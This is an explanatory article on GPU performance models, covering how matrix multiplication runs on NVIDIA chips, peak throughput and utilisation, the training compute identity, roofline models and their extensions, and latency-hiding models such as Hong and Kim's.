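# GPU performance models and the hardware trends behind the growth of deep learning compute

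## How a GPU computes and how its speed is counted

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that does the same arithmetic on many pieces of data at once. Engineers built the first GPUs to draw images, where neighbouring pixels need roughly the same calculation. In 2006 NVIDIA replaced the separate circuits for each drawing step with one uniform set of processing cores. Its later chips also ran scientific computing programs and then deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. GPUs now do most of the arithmetic in deep learning. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, call NVIDIA's datacentre models by far the most widely used chips for AI work. Most of the field's vocabulary is also NVIDIA's.

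GPU performance models predict how long a program will take on a given chip. Engineers use them to choose hardware, find waste in software, and judge chips they cannot yet buy. Researchers who study hardware trends compare chips over years to estimate how much of the growth in AI training came from better chips rather than more of them. Both kinds of work depend on how much arithmetic a program contains and how much a chip can do per second.

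### One matrix product, from launch to result

Multiplying a matrix A with M rows and K columns by a matrix B with K rows and N columns gives a matrix C with M rows and N columns. If all three dimensions are 8,192 and the entries are in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits, each matrix takes up 134 MB.

The CPU starts work on the GPU by launching a kernel, a program that runs on the GPU as one unit. Each launch starts many threads, often millions, which the programmer groups into thread blocks (NVIDIA, *Programming Model*). The GPU assigns each thread block to one streaming multiprocessor (SM), a compute unit repeated across the chip, with its own schedulers, arithmetic units and fast memory. An H100, NVIDIA's 2022 datacentre GPU, has 132 SMs.

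So the library that supplies the kernel has to divide the multiplication into blocks. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* describes the usual way, which is to cut the output C into rectangular tiles and give each thread block one tile to compute. With tiles of 256 by 128, our C splits into 32 × 64 = 2,048 tiles, or fifteen or sixteen per SM on an H100.

SMs run independently of each other. Inside an SM, threads run in groups of 32 called warps, and all the threads in a warp execute the same instruction together. *PIPEWEAVE* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the SM of recent NVIDIA chips as four partitions plus a unit for moving data. Each partition has a scheduler that picks instructions cycle by cycle (one cycle is one tick of the chip's clock) and sends them to the arithmetic units. The unit that matters for a matrix product is the matrix unit, which NVIDIA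 calls the Tensor Core. It multiplies small matrices in one instruction.

The matrix units can only work on numbers that have already reached them, so much of the kernel's code moves data to them. NVIDIA's *Efficient GEMM in CUDA* (GEMM stands for general matrix multiplication) describes the process. A thread block loads the rows and columns it needs in slices, moving along the K dimension, say 64 entries at a time. At each step it copies a 256 × 64 slice of A and a 64 × 128 slice of B from the GPU's main memory into the SM's shared memory, 48 KB in all. The warps then copy pieces of those slices into registers, the storage nearest the arithmetic units. The matrix units multiply the pieces and add the products to running totals, also in registers. After 128 such steps the tile is complete and the block writes it back to main memory. A well-written kernel loads the next slices while it multiplies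 the current ones.

The 32-bit running totals for a 256 × 128 tile take up 128 KB, which is half of the registers in an SM.

### The levels of memory

Memory close to the arithmetic units is fast and small. Memory further away is large, and has a longer latency, the delay between a request and its result. On the H100 the levels are these:

| Level | What can use it | Size on an H100 |
|---|---|---|
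| Registers | A single thread, for its own values | 256 KB per SM |
| Shared memory and L1 cache | The thread blocks on one SM | 256 KB per SM |
| L2 cache | All SMs | 50 MB |
| HBM | All SMs | 80 GB |

HBM (High Bandwidth Memory) is stacked memory that sits beside the chip in the same package. The register figure is calculated from NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Hopper GPU Architecture*, which lists 65,536 32-bit registers per SM. The B200, a newer chip than the H100, has one more level, called tensor memory, according to MLC's *GPU Execution Model*.

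Our three matrices take about 400 MB together, eight times what the L2 cache holds. They have to start and end in HBM, and the H100 can move at most 3.35 trillion bytes per second to or from it. A kernel's speed therefore depends heavily on how often it has to access HBM, sometimes more than on the arithmetic.

### Counting the work

Each entry of C is the sum of K products: one row of A against one column of B. The hardware does this with fused multiply-adds, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. By convention a fused multiply-add counts as two floating-point operations (FLOP). C has M × N entries and each needs K of them, so

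FLOP = 2 × M × N × K.

An exact count would include one fewer addition per entry, since the first product has nothing to be added to, but people usually ignore the difference. Our example takes 2 × 8,192³, or about 1.1 trillion, FLOP. The count grows with the cube of the side, so halving the side cuts the work to an eighth.

FLOP counts floating-point operations, while FLOP/s measures how many are performed per second, but the literature often mixes up the two. NVIDIA's datasheets use "TFLOPS" for trillions of operations per second, while its matrix guide uses "FLOPS" for 2MNK, the number of operations in a matrix multiplication. The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act refers to the total number of operations used to train a model.

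### Why neural networks are mostly matrix products

A neural network layer computes weighted sums of a list of numbers called activations. Training adjusts the weights. If the weights are arranged in a matrix W and the activations for many inputs form the columns of a matrix X, the weighted sums for all the inputs are the single product WX. According to NVIDIA's guide, convolutional layers (common in image models) and recurrent layers also reduce to matrix products. So do the layers of a transformer, the design behind current language models.

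A network also does other work, such as applying a simple function to each output and rescaling the activations between layers. These steps take only a few operations per number, whereas the matrix product in our example takes 16,384 FLOP for each number it produces. This is why *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance*, a programmer's worklog, attributes almost all the FLOP of large deep learning models to matrix multiplication.

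Matrix products take a smaller share of the time than of the arithmetic, because steps that need little arithmetic still have to move data. Zhang and colleagues timed a language model with 32 billion weights on four A100s, the H100's predecessor. Matrix products took 73% of the time while the model processed its prompt and 65% while it generated its answer. Attention, the step that relates the words of a text to each other, took another 8% and 18%. It also consists largely of matrix products, but its kernels fuse them with other steps. Communication between the four chips took most of the remaining time in the prompt phase.

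Training takes three matrix products for every one needed to run a finished network. After computing Y = WX, the training program must work out how the error changes with each weight and with each input to the layer. If G holds how much the error changes with each entry of Y, the changes are GXᵀ for the weights and WᵀG for the inputs, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Each of these two products takes 2MNK FLOP, the same as the first. Since W has M × K weights and X has N columns, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token. This estimate leaves out attention's own products, which add to the total when texts are long.

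### Peak throughput

The peak throughput of a chip is the highest FLOP/s it could reach if every unit worked in every cycle. It follows directly from the structure of the chip:

peak throughput = number of SMs × FLOP per SM per cycle × clock.

NVIDIA's A100 architecture post (2020) gives the formula's inputs for that chip and the older V100. Each SM of a V100 has eight matrix units, and each unit performs 64 FP16 fused multiply-adds per cycle. A fused multiply-add counts as two FLOP, so each SM performs 8 × 64 × 2 = 1,024 FLOP per cycle. An A100's SM has four matrix units that each perform 256 fused multiply-adds per cycle, for a total of 2,048 FLOP. According to an NVIDIA whitepaper, an H100's SM does twice as much matrix work per cycle as an A100's, which makes 4,096 FLOP.

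| Chip | SMs | FLOP per SM per cycle | Clock | Computed peak | NVIDIA's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | 1,024 | 1.53 GHz | 125.3 trillion FLOP/s | 125 trillion |
| A100 | 108 | 2,048 | 1.41 GHz | 311.9 trillion FLOP/s | 312 trillion |
| H100 | 132 | 4,096 | 1.83 GHz | 989.4 trillion FLOP/s | 989.5 trillion |

The figures in the last column come from NVIDIA's *Tesla V100 Performance Guide* and its A100 and H100 datasheets. The H100 figure is half the 1,979 trillion printed in the datasheet, for a reason explained below. The agreement is close in all three rows, but the H100 row is a weaker test because its clock speed is inferred from the whitepaper's statement that the H100 runs about 1.3 times as fast as the A100. Since that ratio is rounded to one decimal place, the clock speed could be anywhere from 1.76 to 1.90 GHz.

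At peak, an H100 would finish our 1.1 trillion FLOP in 1.1 milliseconds and a V100 in 8.8.

Of the formula's three factors, matrix work per SM per cycle has varied the most. Among the GPUs that Zhang and colleagues modelled, it ranges from 512 to 4,096 FLOP, while SM counts range from 78 to 188 and clocks from 1.41 to 2.52 GHz. The B200 fits this pattern. Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia's B200* reports that it has 148 working SMs across two joined dies and clocks similar to the H100's. The extra SMs therefore raise its peak by 12% over the H100, and any further gain has to come from the work each SM does per cycle.

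### What the headline figure leaves out

NVIDIA's figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100 assumes sparsity. Since the A100, the matrix units have been able to skip part of the work if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. NVIDIA counts the skipped operations as though the chip had done them, which doubles the figure. A dense figure assumes that nothing is skipped. NVIDIA developed its recipe for sparse weights for running networks that have already been trained, and in 2020 it described sparse training without a loss of accuracy as an open research problem. Dense figures are therefore the right ones for training compute. Comparing the H100's sparse figure with the A100's dense figure of 312 trillion makes the H100 look 6.3 times as fast, but the ratio of their dense figures is 3.2.

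Each peak speed also applies to only one number format. The A100 reaches 312 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 on its matrix units but only 19.5 trillion in ordinary FP32 arithmetic, which stores each number in 32 bits. Peak speeds are calculated at the chip's boost clock, which it may not sustain under heavy load because of limits on power and heat.

Even the correct peak figure isn't enough to predict a program's speed, because programs fall short of the peak by different amounts. The FLOP/s a program reaches is its attained throughput, and attained throughput divided by peak throughput is its utilisation. *Outperforming cuBLAS on H100*, another programmer's worklog, shows how widely utilisation can vary. On an H100, NVIDIA's own matrix library attained 716 trillion FLOP/s, a utilisation of 72%. On the same hardware, a kernel designed for an older generation of chips attained 32 trillion FLOP/s,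 a utilisation of 3%.

### The training compute identity

Training compute, the total FLOP that goes into training a model, ties all of this together:

training compute = number of chips × peak throughput per chip × utilisation × time.

1,000 H100s training for 30 days at 40% utilisation perform 1,000 × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.4 × 2.59 million seconds, or about 10²⁴ FLOP. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, that is enough to train a network of 10 billion weights on about 17 trillion tokens.

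The equation holds by definition, because utilisation is the fraction that makes the two sides equal. A utilisation figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which peak it was calculated from. Using the sparse peak instead of the dense one halves the utilisation and leaves the training compute unchanged. Changing the number format also changes the peak. If a company moves from FP16 to an 8-bit format with double the peak, and its programs run only 1.5 times as fast, its utilisation falls by a quarter even though training has sped up.

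Performance models can be used to estimate utilisation. Each model estimates a kernel's running time, whether it deals with memory limits, waiting, or the way tiles fill the SMs. Dividing the kernel's FLOP count by this time gives the attained throughput, and dividing that by the peak throughput gives the utilisation. Measurements of whole training clusters show utilisation at a larger scale, where chips also lose time waiting for each other. Peak throughput changes with clock speed, SM counts, matrix units and number formats, while the number of chips and the length of the run depend mostly on budgets and schedules. Because these four factors multiply, their growth rates do too, which makes it possible to estimate each factor's share of the growth in training compute.

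### Three ways to predict a running time

An analytical model calculates a kernel's running time from formulas, using the chip's specifications and a count of the kernel's work. An empirical model fits a curve or a neural network to measured running times and uses it to predict new ones. A simulation model imitates the chip in software, often cycle by cycle, and counts the cycles the kernel takes.

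Zhang and colleagues consider simulators the most faithful type of performance model, but slow and hard to adapt to chips whose inner workings the maker has not published. Formulas, they say, give an answer almost at once but lose some accuracy and often need careful measurements of each chip first. Models that learn from data are also fast, but can be wrong on chips or kernels unlike those in their training data. Zhang and colleagues had a reason to dwell on the weaknesses of each type, because they were arguing for their own hybrid, in which formulas describe the kernel and a small neural network uses that description to predict its running time.

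## The roofline model of arithmetic and memory limits

A kernel can't finish until the chip has done all its arithmetic and moved all its data to or from memory. The roofline model treats the time for the slower of these two tasks as the kernel's minimum running time. Williams, Waterman and Patterson introduced the model for multicore processors in *Roofline* (2008) and expected it to work for GPUs too. The model uses only two numbers about the chip and two about the kernel.

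### The formula and the ridge point

Suppose a kernel performs F FLOP and moves Q bytes to or from main memory, on a chip with peak throughput P and memory bandwidth B. The arithmetic takes at least F/P seconds and the data movement at least Q/B seconds. Even if the chip does both at once,

time ≥ max(F/P, Q/B).

Dividing F by this time gives a limit on speed. The ratio F/Q, the FLOP done per byte moved, is the kernel's arithmetic intensity, so

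attained throughput ≤ min(P, B × arithmetic intensity).

On a graph of throughput against intensity, the memory limit is a sloped line and the arithmetic limit is a flat one, so together they look like a roof. They meet at the ridge point, where B × intensity equals P, so the intensity there is P/B. Faster arithmetic units would not raise the limit for a kernel to the left of the ridge point, which is memory-bound, and more bandwidth would not raise it for a kernel to the right, which is compute-bound.

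For an H100 working in FP16, P is 989 trillion FLOP/s and B is 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so the ridge point is about 295 FLOP per byte. The maximum utilisation of a kernel with a lower intensity is its intensity divided by 295.

Q counts only the bytes that pass between the caches and main memory. If a cache serves repeated reads, Q falls and the intensity rises. Williams and colleagues called this ratio "operational intensity" to distinguish it from older measures that counted traffic between the processor and its cache, but most later work calls it arithmetic intensity.

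The first example in the roofline paper compared two AMD processors that used the same socket and memory. The older one had a ridge point of about 1 FLOP per byte. Its successor had four times the peak throughput and the same bandwidth, which moved the ridge point to 4.4. A program with an intensity below 1 had the same performance limit on both chips.

### Two products on an H100

Multiplying two square FP16 matrices of side n takes 2n³ FLOP. If the chip reads each input once and writes the output once, it moves three matrices of n² numbers at two bytes each, or 6n² bytes. *Set Block Decoding is a Language Model Inference Accelerator* (2025) uses the same count in its roofline code. The intensity is 2n³/(6n²) = n/3 FLOP per byte.

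The product of two square matrices of side 8,192 from the previous section has an arithmetic intensity of 2,731 FLOP per byte, nine times the H100's ridge point. The arithmetic takes at least 1.11 milliseconds and the data movement at least 0.12 milliseconds. Smaller products remain compute-bound down to a side of about 886. At a side of 512, the intensity is 171 FLOP per byte, and memory bandwidth limits the H100 to 58% of its peak arithmetic rate.

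Multiplying an n × n matrix by a single vector takes 2n² FLOP, and the matrix alone occupies 2n² bytes, so the intensity is about 1 FLOP per byte. The H100 can then reach at most 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.34% of its peak. With n at 8,192, reading the matrix takes 40 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.14, so the matrix units are idle more than 99% of the time, however well the programmer writes the kernel.

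The two cases differ in how often the chip uses each number it reads. It uses each entry of A in 8,192 multiplications for the square product, but in only one for the matrix-vector product.

### Training, prompts and generated text

The activation matrix of a neural network layer has one column per token, so the number of tokens in a batch decides where the layer's product sits on the roofline. For a layer with 8,192 × 8,192 weights in FP16, the intensity with N tokens is N/(1 + N/4,096), which is close to N while N is small. On an H100 this gives:

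| Tokens processed together | Intensity (FLOP per byte) | Limit on throughput | Highest utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.35 trillion FLOP/s | 0.34% |
| 32 | 31.8 | 106 trillion FLOP/s | 11% |
| 256 | 241 | 807 trillion FLOP/s | 82% |
| 8,192 | 2,731 | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 100% |

The product becomes compute-bound at about 318 tokens. Training usually puts thousands of tokens through each layer at once, so its matrix products lie well to the right of the ridge point. The two extra products needed to compute gradients use matrices of the same three shapes, so they have the same intensity. *Compression Trinity* (2026) also classifies language model pretraining as compute-bound. Processing a long prompt is compute-bound too, because the model has all of the prompt's tokens from the start and can process them together.

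Generating text is different because each new token depends on the one before it. For a single user, every step is a series of matrix-vector products that reads all the weights to produce one token. A network of 10 billion weights takes up 20 GB in FP16. An H100 needs 6 milliseconds to read that much, while the arithmetic would take 0.02 milliseconds, so reading the weights limits it to at most 167 tokens per second for one user.

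Companies that serve language models get around this by batching, or generating text for many users at once, so that each weight read from memory is used for many tokens. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts generation for a single user at one to two FLOP per byte and describes batching as a shift to the right along the roofline. Batching helps attention much less because each user's text has its own stored keys and values (results from earlier tokens that the model rereads at every step). *GQLA* (2026) reports an intensity of about 1 for standard attention during generation.

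The right batch size depends on the chip. *GQLA* compares NVIDIA's H800, which has the same ridge point as the H100, with the H20-3e, an export-restricted chip with about a seventh of the arithmetic throughput and more memory bandwidth. The H20-3e's ridge point is only about 31, so a batch of 100 tokens is compute-bound on that chip but memory-bound on the H800. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) gives such switches between memory and compute limits as one reason speed is hard to predict across GPU generations.

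### Hierarchical, cache-aware and instruction rooflines

The basic model has one level of memory. The hierarchical roofline gives each level its own bandwidth and intensity, and the lowest of the resulting limits applies. *Roofline Performance Model* (Kwack, 2026) works through a physics example that updates each point of a three-dimensional grid from its six neighbours. Each update takes 7 FLOP and touches eight 8-byte numbers, so the intensity at the L1 cache is 7/64, or 0.11. If the caches serve all but one read and one write, only 16 bytes per update reach main memory, so the intensity there is 0.44. The difference between the two values shows how much data the caches reuse.

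Ding and Williams (2019), in *An Instruction Roofline Model for GPUs*, give the V100's bandwidths as 14 trillion bytes per second at L1, 3.0 trillion at L2 and 0.83 trillion at HBM. A peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s puts the ridge points at about 9, 42 and 151 FLOP per byte, respectively. A kernel can exceed the HBM ridge point and still be limited by L2 bandwidth, which the basic model would not show. *Hierarchical Roofline Performance Analysis for Deep Learning Applications* (2020) explains how to get the traffic at each level from the counters in NVIDIA's profiler.

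The cache-aware roofline also draws a slope for each level, but it counts every byte that the program loads or stores, wherever the data is, and measures each level's bandwidth from that level to the core. A program then has a single intensity and appears as a single point. *Rooflines* (Ilic, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a loop that repeatedly reads the same data from the L3 cache. Main memory supplies the data only on the first pass, so in the original model the program's main-memory intensity rises with every repetition and its point moves right. In the cache-aware model, the intensity stays the same and the point moves up as the program speeds up.

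A programmer can calculate the cache-aware intensity from the code without predicting cache behavior. However, the cache-aware model needs measured bandwidths, while the original model can use datasheet values. *The Roofline Model* (Coles, 2021) reproduces a test of the cache-aware version on an Intel desktop processor, in which small test programs matched the predicted limits with a relative error of about 8%.

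Both versions still count FLOP, which is a problem for programs that do little floating-point arithmetic. Ding and Williams replaced FLOP with warp instructions. The V100 has 80 SMs, each with four schedulers that can each issue one instruction per cycle. At 1.53 GHz, the peak is 80 × 4 × 1.53 billion, or 489.6 billion warp instructions per second. They measured memory traffic in 32-byte transactions, the unit in which the GPU moves data. HBM can deliver 25.9 billion transactions per second, which puts the ridge point at about 19 instructions per transaction.

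Counting transactions also reveals wasteful memory access. When the 32 threads of a warp read 32 neighbouring FP32 numbers, the GPU needs four transactions. If the numbers are scattered, the same instruction can need 32 transactions. The instruction roofline also shows the performance lost when a branch leaves some threads in a warp idle while the others work.

Hepkema, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Over the Memory Wall, Into the Instruction Wall*, used this version to explain why database queries sped up less than memory bandwidth increased on a larger GPU. They ran a standard set of queries on NVIDIA's small L4 and on the much larger GPU in its GH200. The GH200 had 13.4 times the memory bandwidth but was only 5.2 times as fast on the largest dataset that both could hold. Its instruction throughput was only 2.5 times as high, so the ridge point fell from 44 to 8.3 instructions per transaction,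 and many kernels that had been memory-bound became compute-bound. Fewer than 1% of the instructions were floating-point operations, so a roofline based on FLOP would have put nearly all of these kernels far to the left of the ridge point on both chips and classified them as memory-bound.

### The model's assumptions

The roofline model needs few inputs because it makes strong assumptions about how a kernel runs. Williams, Yang and Wang list several in *Roofline Performance Modeling for HPC and Deep Learning Applications*, including that work is spread evenly and that arithmetic overlaps perfectly with data movement. Real kernels can break each of these assumptions.

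The roofline formula assumes that arithmetic and memory transfers overlap perfectly, so it takes the longer of their two times. With no overlap, the kernel would take the sum of the two, which is at most twice the longer time. The sum reaches that maximum at the ridge point, where the two times are equal. *Microbenchmark-Driven Analytical Performance Modeling Across Modern GPU Architectures* (2026) describes how the overlap assumption partly fails on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, such as the B200. Data passes through a copying unit and tensor memory before it reaches the matrix units, and these steps add delays that the formula leaves out.

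The peak figures assume full parallelism, meaning that every SM has work. Kwack gives the example of a kernel written for an older GPU with 16 SMs and run on a V100, which has 80. If the kernel still uses only 16, it can reach at most a fifth of the arithmetic peak. Its memory limit falls by less, because one SM can draw more than an equal share of the HBM bandwidth. A kernel written for the right chip can also leave SMs idle when its tiles don't divide evenly among the SMs.

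The roofline model leaves out latency. A chip reaches its full bandwidth only if it has enough memory requests in flight. *From 80x to 385x* (2026) describes several rounds of tuning a search kernel. An early version used 45% of the main-memory bandwidth, 14% of the L2 bandwidth and 30% of the capacity to issue instructions. No limit on the roofline explained its speed, because the kernel spent its time waiting. Each thread used 121 registers, so the SMs held only a third of the warps they had room to track. The final version used 46 registers per thread and reached 77% of the L2 bandwidth.

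The intensity of n/3 assumes that each matrix moves between HBM and the chip only once. In our product of side 8,192, each thread block needs 6.3 MB of input for its tile. If the L2 cache supplied none of the input that blocks share, the 2,048 blocks would read 12.9 GB from HBM, and the product would take 3.8 milliseconds instead of 1.1.

The search kernel from *TileMaxSim* (2026), which compares every token of a query with every token of a document, has the same problem. For a query of 1,024 tokens, it read the documents 16 times and reached 15.4% of peak throughput, while a competing kernel read them once and reached 44.9%. Programmers often have to measure memory traffic to know a kernel's real arithmetic intensity. *Estimating GPU Roofline Arithmetic Intensity with Off-the-Shelf LLMs and Compiler Artifacts* (2026) tests whether language models can estimate it instead, using reference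 values from hardware counters averaged over ten runs for each case.

**One kind of arithmetic.** A deep learning program mixes matrix instructions with slower ones. Kwack estimates the V100's practical limits as about 100 trillion FLOP/s for FP16 on the matrix units and 15 trillion for FP32 fused multiply-adds. If a program does a tenth of its operations in FP32 and the two kinds of work don't overlap, its limit drops to about 64 trillion FLOP/s.

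*Microbenchmark-Driven Analytical Performance Modeling Across Modern GPU Architectures* reports that the B200 sustains 1,100 to 1,400 trillion FLOP/s on its matrix units, compared with 2,250 trillion on the datasheet. Its memory bandwidth is closer to the stated value, at 6.8 to 7.1 trillion bytes per second compared with 8.0 trillion. Using measured values in the roofline model would reduce the error these gaps cause, but would require testing each chip first.

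### How far real kernels fall below the bound

The bound can be a poor estimate of a particular program's running time. In our example, it is 1.1 milliseconds for any kernel. At the speeds of the two H100 kernels from the previous section, the product would take 1.5 milliseconds with NVIDIA's matrix library and 34 milliseconds with the kernel designed for older chips.

*Microbenchmark-Driven Analytical Performance Modeling Across Modern GPU Architectures* reports errors of more than 90% when the plain formula is used to predict how long modern kernels take. An estimate that is 90% too low is a tenth of the true time. Overstated peaks explain a factor of two at most, so delays and poor use of the chip would have to account for most of such a gap. The formula can also predict too long a time. The large cache on AMD's MI300A delivers 17.2 trillion bytes per second, against 5.3 trillion from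 HBM. If an engineer counts reads from that cache as HBM traffic, the kernel can run faster than its supposed limit.

Williams and colleagues wrote that a model "need not be perfect, just insightful", and they did not offer the roofline as a forecast. They compared it to Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from parallel hardware by the part of a program that must run in sequence. They answered the complaint about latency by drawing lower limits, called ceilings, below the main roof for programs that lack a particular optimisation. One ceiling shows the bandwidth a program gets if it doesn't request data early enough to hide the wait. The ceiling just above a kernel's measured speed shows a programmer what to fix next, and the gap to the following ceiling shows how much the fix might gain.

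They tested the model on four kernels and four processors, and all 16 results fell between the ceilings they listed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any speed below the roof falls between some pair of ceilings. The fact that the programmers had improved the kernels in the ways the ceilings suggested is more useful evidence. Even after those improvements, speeds ranged from just under half of the limit set by the roof to almost all of it.

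There is better evidence that the model can identify which resource limits a kernel. *TileMaxSim* used the formula to predict that, for documents of 1,024 tokens, its search would switch from memory-bound to compute-bound at a query length of 415 tokens. The measured switch came between 256 and 512 tokens, consistent with the prediction, even though the kernels on either side of it performed well below the roofline.

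Engineers can also use the bound to decide when to stop tuning. The search kernel in *From 80x to 385x* ended at 77% of the L2 bandwidth, so further tuning of the same design could make it at most 1.3 times as fast. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a set of 235 kernel-writing problems for the B200, scores solutions against a bound of this type and reports that NVIDIA's kernel teams measure their work the same way. AMD's *Model op performance without a trace* (2026) recommends using the formula to compare layers before running them, but warns that real kernels won't reach the limit. These comparisons are reliable only if the layers fall short of their limits by similar amounts.

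## How threads hide the wait for memory, and models of it

A read from main memory takes several hundred clock cycles, and the warp that issued it usually can't continue until the data arrives. The SM runs other warps in the meantime, a technique called latency hiding. The roofline model assumes latency hiding works perfectly, but an early version of the search kernel in the previous section spent most of its time waiting.

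Switching between warps takes almost no time. All the warps on an SM keep their values in its registers the whole time, so the SM doesn't have to save one warp's state before it runs another. In each cycle, a scheduler picks a warp whose next instruction has its inputs ready and issues that instruction. If no warp is ready, the scheduler issues nothing.

### How much data must be in flight

Little's law, from the study of queues, gives the amount of work that must be in progress at once to sustain a given throughput:

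work in flight = latency × throughput.

Volkov (*Understanding Latency Hiding on GPUs*, 2016) multiplied latency by throughput to calculate how many instructions each SM must have in flight on a 2014 NVIDIA Maxwell chip. An addition takes 6 cycles, and an SM can start four per cycle, each for a whole warp, so it needs 24 additions in flight to keep its arithmetic units busy. A load from main memory takes 368 cycles, but memory bandwidth limits each SM to 0.081 loads per cycle, so 30 loads in flight are enough. The wait for memory is about 60 times as long as the wait for an addition, but hiding it takes only a quarter more instructions in flight.

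The same calculation for an H100 needs its memory latency. Volkov measured 301 to 513 cycles on five NVIDIA chips released between 2006 and 2014, or 268 to 366 nanoseconds at their clock speeds. The H100 is a much larger chip and its latency may well be longer, so the table also includes 500 nanoseconds. The H100's 132 SMs share a memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second.

| Latency | Bytes in flight, whole chip | Per SM | Warp loads per SM, at 4 bytes per thread |
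|---|---|---|---|
| 268 ns | 0.90 MB | 6.8 KB | 53 |
| 366 ns | 1.23 MB | 9.3 KB | 73 |
| 500 ns | 1.68 MB | 12.7 KB | 99 |

An H100's SM can hold 64 warps. If each warp has one load in flight and each thread reads 4 bytes, the SM has 8,192 bytes in flight, which is enough to use its full share of the memory bandwidth only if the latency is below 323 nanoseconds. Programmers can get more data in flight from the same warps by making each thread read 16 bytes at once, or by issuing several loads before using the result of the first.

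The figures in the table are minimums, because latency rises when the memory system is busy. On the Maxwell chip, Volkov needed 46 warps to reach 95% of the highest bandwidth he could sustain, rather than the 30 that Little's law suggests.

### Occupancy

Occupancy is the number of warps resident on an SM as a share of the maximum it can hold. Registers often limit it. An H100's SM has 65,536 registers, so it can hold its maximum of 64 warps only if each thread uses 32 or fewer. Shared memory can also run out first, and very small thread blocks can leave warp slots unused because an SM can hold only a limited number of blocks.

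The matrix product from the first section has low occupancy for this reason. The running totals for one tile fill half of an SM's registers. A second block's totals would fill the other half and leave no registers for anything else, so only one block fits. If that block has eight warps, the occupancy is 8 out of 64, or 12.5%.

NVIDIA and others long advised programmers to raise occupancy, since more warps give the schedulers more to choose from. But occupancy counts only warps, and the number of instructions or bytes in flight, which Little's law is about, can vary widely for the same number of warps.

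### The Hong and Kim model

Hong and Kim's *Memory-level and Thread-level Parallelism Aware GPU Architecture Performance Analytical Model* (2009) presented what they believed was the first analytical model for GPUs. It predicts a kernel's running time by comparing how many warps the memory system can serve at once with how many the SM can run while one warp waits for memory.

The model uses these quantities, with all times in clock cycles:

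- N is the number of warps resident on an SM.
- L is the latency of one memory instruction, and D is the shortest gap between the memory instructions of two successive warps.
- m is the number of memory instructions in each warp, and M is their total latency.
- C is the time the SM takes to issue all of one warp's instructions.

Memory warp parallelism (MWP) is the largest number of warps per SM that can access memory during one wait:

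MWP = min(L/D, W, N).

W is the number of warps per SM whose loads would use all the memory bandwidth. Little's law, applied to one SM, gives W = bandwidth × L / (clock × bytes per warp load × number of SMs).

Computation warp parallelism (CWP) is the number of warps the SM can run during one wait, plus the waiting warp itself:

CWP = min((M + C)/C, N).

The running time then depends on which of the two is larger.

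| Case | Condition | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Too few warps | MWP = CWP = N | M + C + (C/m) × (MWP − 1) |
| Memory sets the pace | CWP ≥ MWP | M × N/MWP + (C/m) × (MWP − 1) |
| Arithmetic sets the pace | MWP > CWP | L + C × N |

In the first case, all the waits overlap, so the SM takes about as long as a single warp would, plus a short delay as each of the others starts. In the second, the memory system serves MWP warps at a time, so the N warps take N/MWP turns, and nearly all the arithmetic happens during the waits. In the third, the SM always has a warp to run, and only one wait adds to the total time.

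If a kernel has more thread blocks than the SMs can hold at once, the model multiplies the result by the number of rounds. Barriers, where the warps of a block wait for each other, add a term proportional to D. The printed condition for the second case also covers any kernel with C greater than M. This seems to be a mistake, since the paper's discussion of such a kernel leads to the third formula.

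Hong and Kim worked through a short matrix multiplication on a GPU with 16 SMs, a 1 GHz clock and 80 GB/s of bandwidth. Each SM holds 20 warps, and each warp executes 33 instructions, six of them memory reads. An instruction takes 4 cycles to issue, because an SM of that era had eight arithmetic units for the 32 threads of a warp. Issuing a warp's 33 instructions therefore takes C = 132 cycles.

They assumed that the threads of a warp read scattered addresses, so that each read needs 32 memory transactions. The first transaction takes 420 cycles and each additional one adds 10, which makes L 730 cycles and D 320. The first column below shows their results. The second shows what the same formulas give for a kernel whose threads read neighbouring addresses, so that one transaction serves the whole warp.

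| | Scattered reads | Neighbouring reads |
|---|---|---|
| L | 730 | 420 |
| D | 320 | 4 |
| M = 6 × L | 4,380 | 2,520 |
| W | 28.6 | 16.4 |
| MWP | 2.28 | 16.4 |
| CWP | 20 | 20 |
| Cycles without barriers | 38,450 | 3,411 |
| Cycles with barriers | 50,738 | 3,771 |

Memory limits the kernel's speed in both columns, but for different reasons. With neighbouring reads, the largest term is 3,072 cycles, the time needed to move the kernel's 246 KB at 80 GB/s, which is the roofline's memory limit. With scattered reads, the gap between memory instructions lets only 2.28 warps per SM wait for memory at once, and the kernel takes 13 times as long. A roofline estimate based only on the bytes the program requests would miss most of this slowdown.

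Hong and Kim tested the model on four NVIDIA GPUs. The geometric mean of the absolute error was 5.4% on small test kernels and 13.3% on six applications. The 5.4% partly reflects fitting, because they chose L and D to match the same test kernels. A geometric mean also gives large errors less weight than an ordinary average. They found the predictions very sensitive to MWP. They left caches out of the model because these chips had none for ordinary reads from main memory.

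One version of a face-classification kernel ran no faster when its occupancy rose from 35% to 100%. The model explained this result, which occupancy could not. In the simplest version of that kernel, scattered reads limited MWP to about 2, so extra warps only lengthened the queue for memory.

### Speed at low occupancy

Volkov (2010), in *Better Performance at Lower Occupancy*, pointed out that NVIDIA's libraries had become faster while their occupancy fell. On the same chip, version 2.0 of the matrix library ran 1.6 times as fast as version 1.1, at 33% occupancy instead of 67%. The Fourier transform library doubled its speed as occupancy fell from 33% to 17%. The comparison shows that a kernel can be fast without high occupancy, but not that low occupancy makes it fast, because the new versions differed in other ways too.

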